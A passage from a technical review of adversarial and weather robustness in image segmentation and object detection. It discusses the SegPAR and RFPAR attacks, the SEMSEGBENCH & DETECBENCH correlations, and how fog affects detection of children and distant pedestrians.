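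The paper doesn't measure IoU by object size, so this explanation is likely but not proven. Its formula also gives a class a score of zero when a few stray pixels are labeled as that class in an image that doesn't contain it. Some of the drop in the image-wise score could therefore come from small false patches rather than missed birds.

The gap between the two scores doesn't appear on Cityscapes, where a PSPNet trained entirely on attacked images had a class-wise mIoU of 20.3 and an image-wise mIoU of 22.7 under attack. Image-wise mIoU can still hide failures on distant people, because they often share a street image with nearer people, who cover more pixels and so dominate that image's score for the person class.

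On clean images, the same training lowered PSPNet's pixel accuracy from 93.1% to 83.3% but its class-wise mIoU from 66.3 to 31.2. Such a large drop in mIoU with a much smaller drop in accuracy means that the model does very badly on classes with few pixels. The paper doesn't report per-class scores for this model, but on Cityscapes those classes include riders, traffic lights and signs.

Models trained on half clean and half attacked images did even worse under attack. All their scores fell to nearly zero, although such models had seemed somewhat robust in earlier tests with weaker attacks.

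### Searching class by class

The SegPAR attack treats small classes as targets in their own right. It is also a noise attack rather than a weather attack. It changes a few per cent of the pixels to extreme colours, using only the segmenter's final labels, and is limited to 1,000 queries per image.

An earlier method, RFPAR, searches the whole image for the pixels that flip the most labels when changed. According to Song, Go and colleagues, this search tends to concentrate its queries on a few large or easily disturbed regions. SegPAR instead crops the image around each class the segmenter finds and searches each region separately. It aims to change about 5% of the pixels in every region, so a pedestrian of 1,000 pixels gets about 50 altered pixels, however much of the image is road.

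With DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, the IoU for persons, riders, traffic signs and traffic lights fell sharply within about 200 queries, much earlier than with RFPAR. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for individual classes. Both methods used the same reward in this comparison, so the class-by-class approach probably explains the difference, though part of that approach is simply guaranteeing each class a share of the altered pixels.

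The averages on 100 Cityscapes images show how much the complete attack, which also has an improved reward, lowers mIoU:

| Segmenter | No attack | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 0.798 | 0.176 | 0.101 |
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.057 |
| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.527 | 0.481 |

SegFormer and SETR use transformers, which combine information from the whole image, and both held up better than the two older designs.

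Robustness to one attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. A PSPNet defended by DDC-AT, which trains on half clean and half attacked images, kept an mIoU of 0.405 under SegPAR. Under the ten attacks by Halmosi and colleagues, a PSPNet with the same defence fell to almost zero. Those attacks used gradients and could change every pixel slightly, whereas SegPAR had no access to gradients and could change at most a few per cent of the pixels.

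### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to fog?

A developer would save a lot of work if a model that withstands noise attacks also withstood bad weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) is the broadest test of whether this robustness carries over, with 76 segmenters and 61 detectors. It compares each model's score under optimized noise with its score under unoptimized corruptions, such as rendered fog, snow, frost and motion blur at a set strength.

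For segmenters, the link between robustness to adversarial noise and robustness to corruptions depends on how the noise is limited. When each colour value could change by up to 8 steps, almost all the models scored near zero, so comparing them reveals little. A gentler attack, which limited the total size of the change, left more to compare. For that attack, the paper's main text reports a positive but not strong correlation, its summary table lists the correlation as strong, and its appendix reports no high correlation. A weak to moderate correlation is about the most one can conclude.

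For detectors, tested on COCO's everyday photographs, the researchers found no link between the two. But the detectors' scores were also very low, because the benchmark takes each detector's worst result over all the corruptions, and nearly every detector failed on motion blur and fog rendered with depth. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Accuracy on clean images was a much better predictor of the score under corruptions, correlating strongly for detectors and somewhat for segmenters. Transformer-based models also performed better under corruptions in both tasks.

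Training Kotyan and Vargas's detector on adversarial noise helped against frost and low contrast but made it much worse in fog and snow, which is consistent with the other detector results. Neither experiment included weather optimized to fool the model, so whether resistance to noise helps against adversarial fog remains untested.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also checked whether fixed corruptions predict results in real bad weather. Segmenters trained on Cityscapes that did well on average across all 15 synthetic corruptions also tended to do well on ACDC's real images. The correlation was strong for synthetic snow but weak for synthetic fog, perhaps because only about a quarter of ACDC is foggy. A correlation can show which of two segmenters will do better in real fog, but not how many pedestrians either will miss, so the paper goes too far in concluding that collecting real bad-weather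 images is unnecessary.

The paper's treatment of small objects has the same problem. It justifies reporting only overall mAP on the grounds that detectors with a high overall mAP also had a high mAP for small objects, both on clean images and in synthetic fog. But if every detector kept 80% of its score on large objects in fog and only 40% on small ones, overall mAP and small-object mAP would still rank the detectors in nearly the same order, and the overall score would not show the greater loss on small objects.

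### Children and distant adults in fog

Road images make it hard to tell why fog hides some pedestrians and not others, because size, distance and clothing all vary at once. In this calculation, the fog has a visibility of about 150 metres and the wall behind the pedestrian has a brightness of 130, as in the earlier fog example. The child is 1.1 metres tall.

| Pedestrian | Height in the image | Contrast with the wall |
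|---|---|---|
| Adult in a dark coat, 30 m | 40 pixels | 44 |
| Child in a dark coat, 30 m | 26 pixels | 44 |
| Adult in a dark coat, 46 m | 26 pixels | 32 |
| Adult in a grey coat, 30 m | 40 pixels | 11 |

A smaller body costs pixels but no contrast. Clothing close to the colour of the background costs contrast but no pixels. Distance costs both.

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) separated some of these factors using the CARLA driving simulator. For each experiment, they filled the simulated town with one type of pedestrian, set the fog to one of five strengths, and collected about 1,000 images. They used a DETR detector trained on everyday photographs, and the fog was not optimized to fool it.

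DETR was worse at detecting children than adults at every fog strength, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The largest gap in recall between body sizes was 9.5 points in clear air, 5.1 in half-strength fog and 3.2 in 75% fog, before rising to 5.0 in the thickest. Recall fell for everyone as the fog thickened, and when a detector misses most adults too, there is little room left for a gap. The smaller gaps in fog therefore don't show that detection became fairer to children.

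Confidence was lower for more distant pedestrians and fell further in thicker fog. Close to the car, the difference between children and adults disappeared. But Pathiraja and colleagues judged distance by the area of the box, so a child at 30 metres and an adult at 46 would both fall in their "farther" group. The child is nearer and has more contrast, so the comparison probably understates how much worse detection is for a child than for an adult at the same spot. Using box area may also explain why the gap closes near the car, since a child whose box is large enough to count as "closer" has plenty of pixels.

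The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of clothing. Pathiraja and colleagues chose pedestrians in similar clothes to keep the comparisons fair. Based on maps of the detector's attention, they suspect that it responds to the whole figure rather than to exposed skin. They say they had no data on the same person in different outfits, and they did not measure contrast. A direct test would keep the same pedestrian in the same place and change only the brightness of the coat, but CARLA's fixed catalogue of pedestrians made this difficult.

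Thick fog also produced false pedestrian detections, some with a confidence as high as 0.8. An attack that optimizes fog only to lower the confidence of boxes around real objects would not search for these errors.

In lidar-based detection, the details of the simulated fog can matter more for small road users than for cars. When *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) changed the assumed mix of droplet sizes in moderate fog, accuracy clearly fell for cyclists and pedestrians but hardly changed for cars.

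### Pedestrian scores in the weather attacks

Few papers on attacks or searches that use weather or blur report results for pedestrians, and none of those below breaks its results down by the size of the person.

| Work | Perturbation | What the scores cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Optimized rain | Average over classes only |
| Acoustic blur attack | Optimized camera blur | Each class, including people |
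| Bouzidi and colleagues | Optimized blur against trackers | People only |
| Zarei and colleagues | Generated scenes | Cars, lorries and drones |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Guided search over several kinds of weather | Vehicles only |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Sweep of simulated weather | Stop signs only |
| Pettersen and Zhu | Search for the weather strength at first failure | Best-recognized object in each image |
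| Batten and Lomuscio | Lidar training with false echoes and shifted points | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians |

The acoustic attack hid every class in all the simulated cases, so its figures don't show whether people disappear before cars do.

Researchers have studied unoptimized weather more thoroughly. Mahin and colleagues reported separate results for people and cars in real fog, rain and snow, and Akbar and Siddiqui split their results for random rain by object size. Nobody appears to have repeated that comparison with optimized streaks.

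Researchers could answer part of this question from the KITTI rain experiment without running a new attack. KITTI's labels give the class and height of every box, so anyone with the saved detections could score pedestrians separately. The detectors that the rain was not optimized against would be the most informative, because the attacked detector's average of 5.6 leaves little room for differences between classes.
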